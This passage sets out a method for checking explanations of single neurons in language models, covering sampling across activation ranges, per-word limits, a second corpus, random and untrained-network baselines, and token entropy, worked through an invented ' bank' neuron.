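The first step is to sample texts from the whole range of a neuron's activations. Dividing the range into equal intervals, as Bricken and colleagues did, would reveal all three triggers of the invented neuron. The sample from each interval has to be large enough. If a concept accounts for 10 percent of the firings in an interval, 20 random texts will miss it 12 percent of the time, and 29 texts are needed to bring that below 5 percent. Reporting how many firings each interval contains also helps, because otherwise a rare trigger looks as important as a common one.

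Next, the researcher can limit each word to, for example, two texts and fill the gaps with texts from further down the ranking. Variants such as " bank" and " Bank" should count as one word. The limit can reveal other triggers, but it can also create false ones. A neuron that detects only " bank" would be left with two texts containing that word and 18 on which it barely fires. Setting a minimum activation prevents this, and reporting how many texts the limit removed shows how much the neuron depends on one word.

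A second corpus should differ in kind from the first. A corpus that rarely contains " bank" is useful for testing a supposed " bank" detector, because other triggers can then appear among the top activations. Other candidates from testingthewaters include system prompts and "glitch tokens", on which models behave oddly. The researcher should apply the same minimum activation to both corpora instead of comparing the top ten sentences from each. In the BERT study, the activation ranges of the top ten sentences overlapped in only 38 percent of comparisons between corpora, so the strongest sentences in one corpus could have weak activations compared with those in another.

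The procedure needs two baselines. For random directions, the researcher replaces a neuron's input weights with random numbers, scales them to the same length and adjusts the constant b so that the new unit fires as often as the original neuron. For an untrained network, the researcher randomises each weight matrix but keeps its mean and variance, as Heap and colleagues did. If real neurons score no better than random directions, the score may only reflect how the layer arranges its inputs. If they score no better than neurons in the untrained network, token vectors and the architecture are enough to explain the score. A test of word senses still needs shuffled labels in addition to these baselines.

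The last check is to report the entropy of the triggering tokens. If p(v) is the share of the neuron's total activation that falls on token v, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

In the invented neuron, " bank" has half of the total activation and the other two words have a quarter each, so

H = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits

The effective number of tokens is 2 to the power of H, or about 2.8. In the top 20 texts, " bank" has all the activation, so H is 0 and the effective number is 1. Heap and colleagues calculated entropy from only the most activating examples, which would hide the other two words here. The calculation should cover the whole range of activations.

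H depends on how many firings are sampled and whether different spellings of a word are merged. With one firing from each of 20 texts, H cannot exceed 4.3 bits, even for a neuron that responds to thousands of words. If four spellings of " bank" have equal shares of the firings, H is 2 bits unless the researcher merges them first. Gao and colleagues' effective number of tokens, which uses average squared activations, would be about 2.2 for the invented neuron if it fires on every occurrence of the three words. This measure gives more weight to strong firings than H does and is less affected by how common each word is.

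Entropy does not count concepts, since a neuron for French text fires on many tokens and a neuron for three unrelated words fires on few. It is more useful alongside an explanation score, provided that both cover the whole activation range:

| Entropy | Explanation score | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | One word or a few, which random networks can also produce |
| Low | Low | A few words that the description missed, as with "Christian" |
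| High | High | A property that many words share, such as being French |
| High | Low | Several concepts, or one that the explainer did not recognise |
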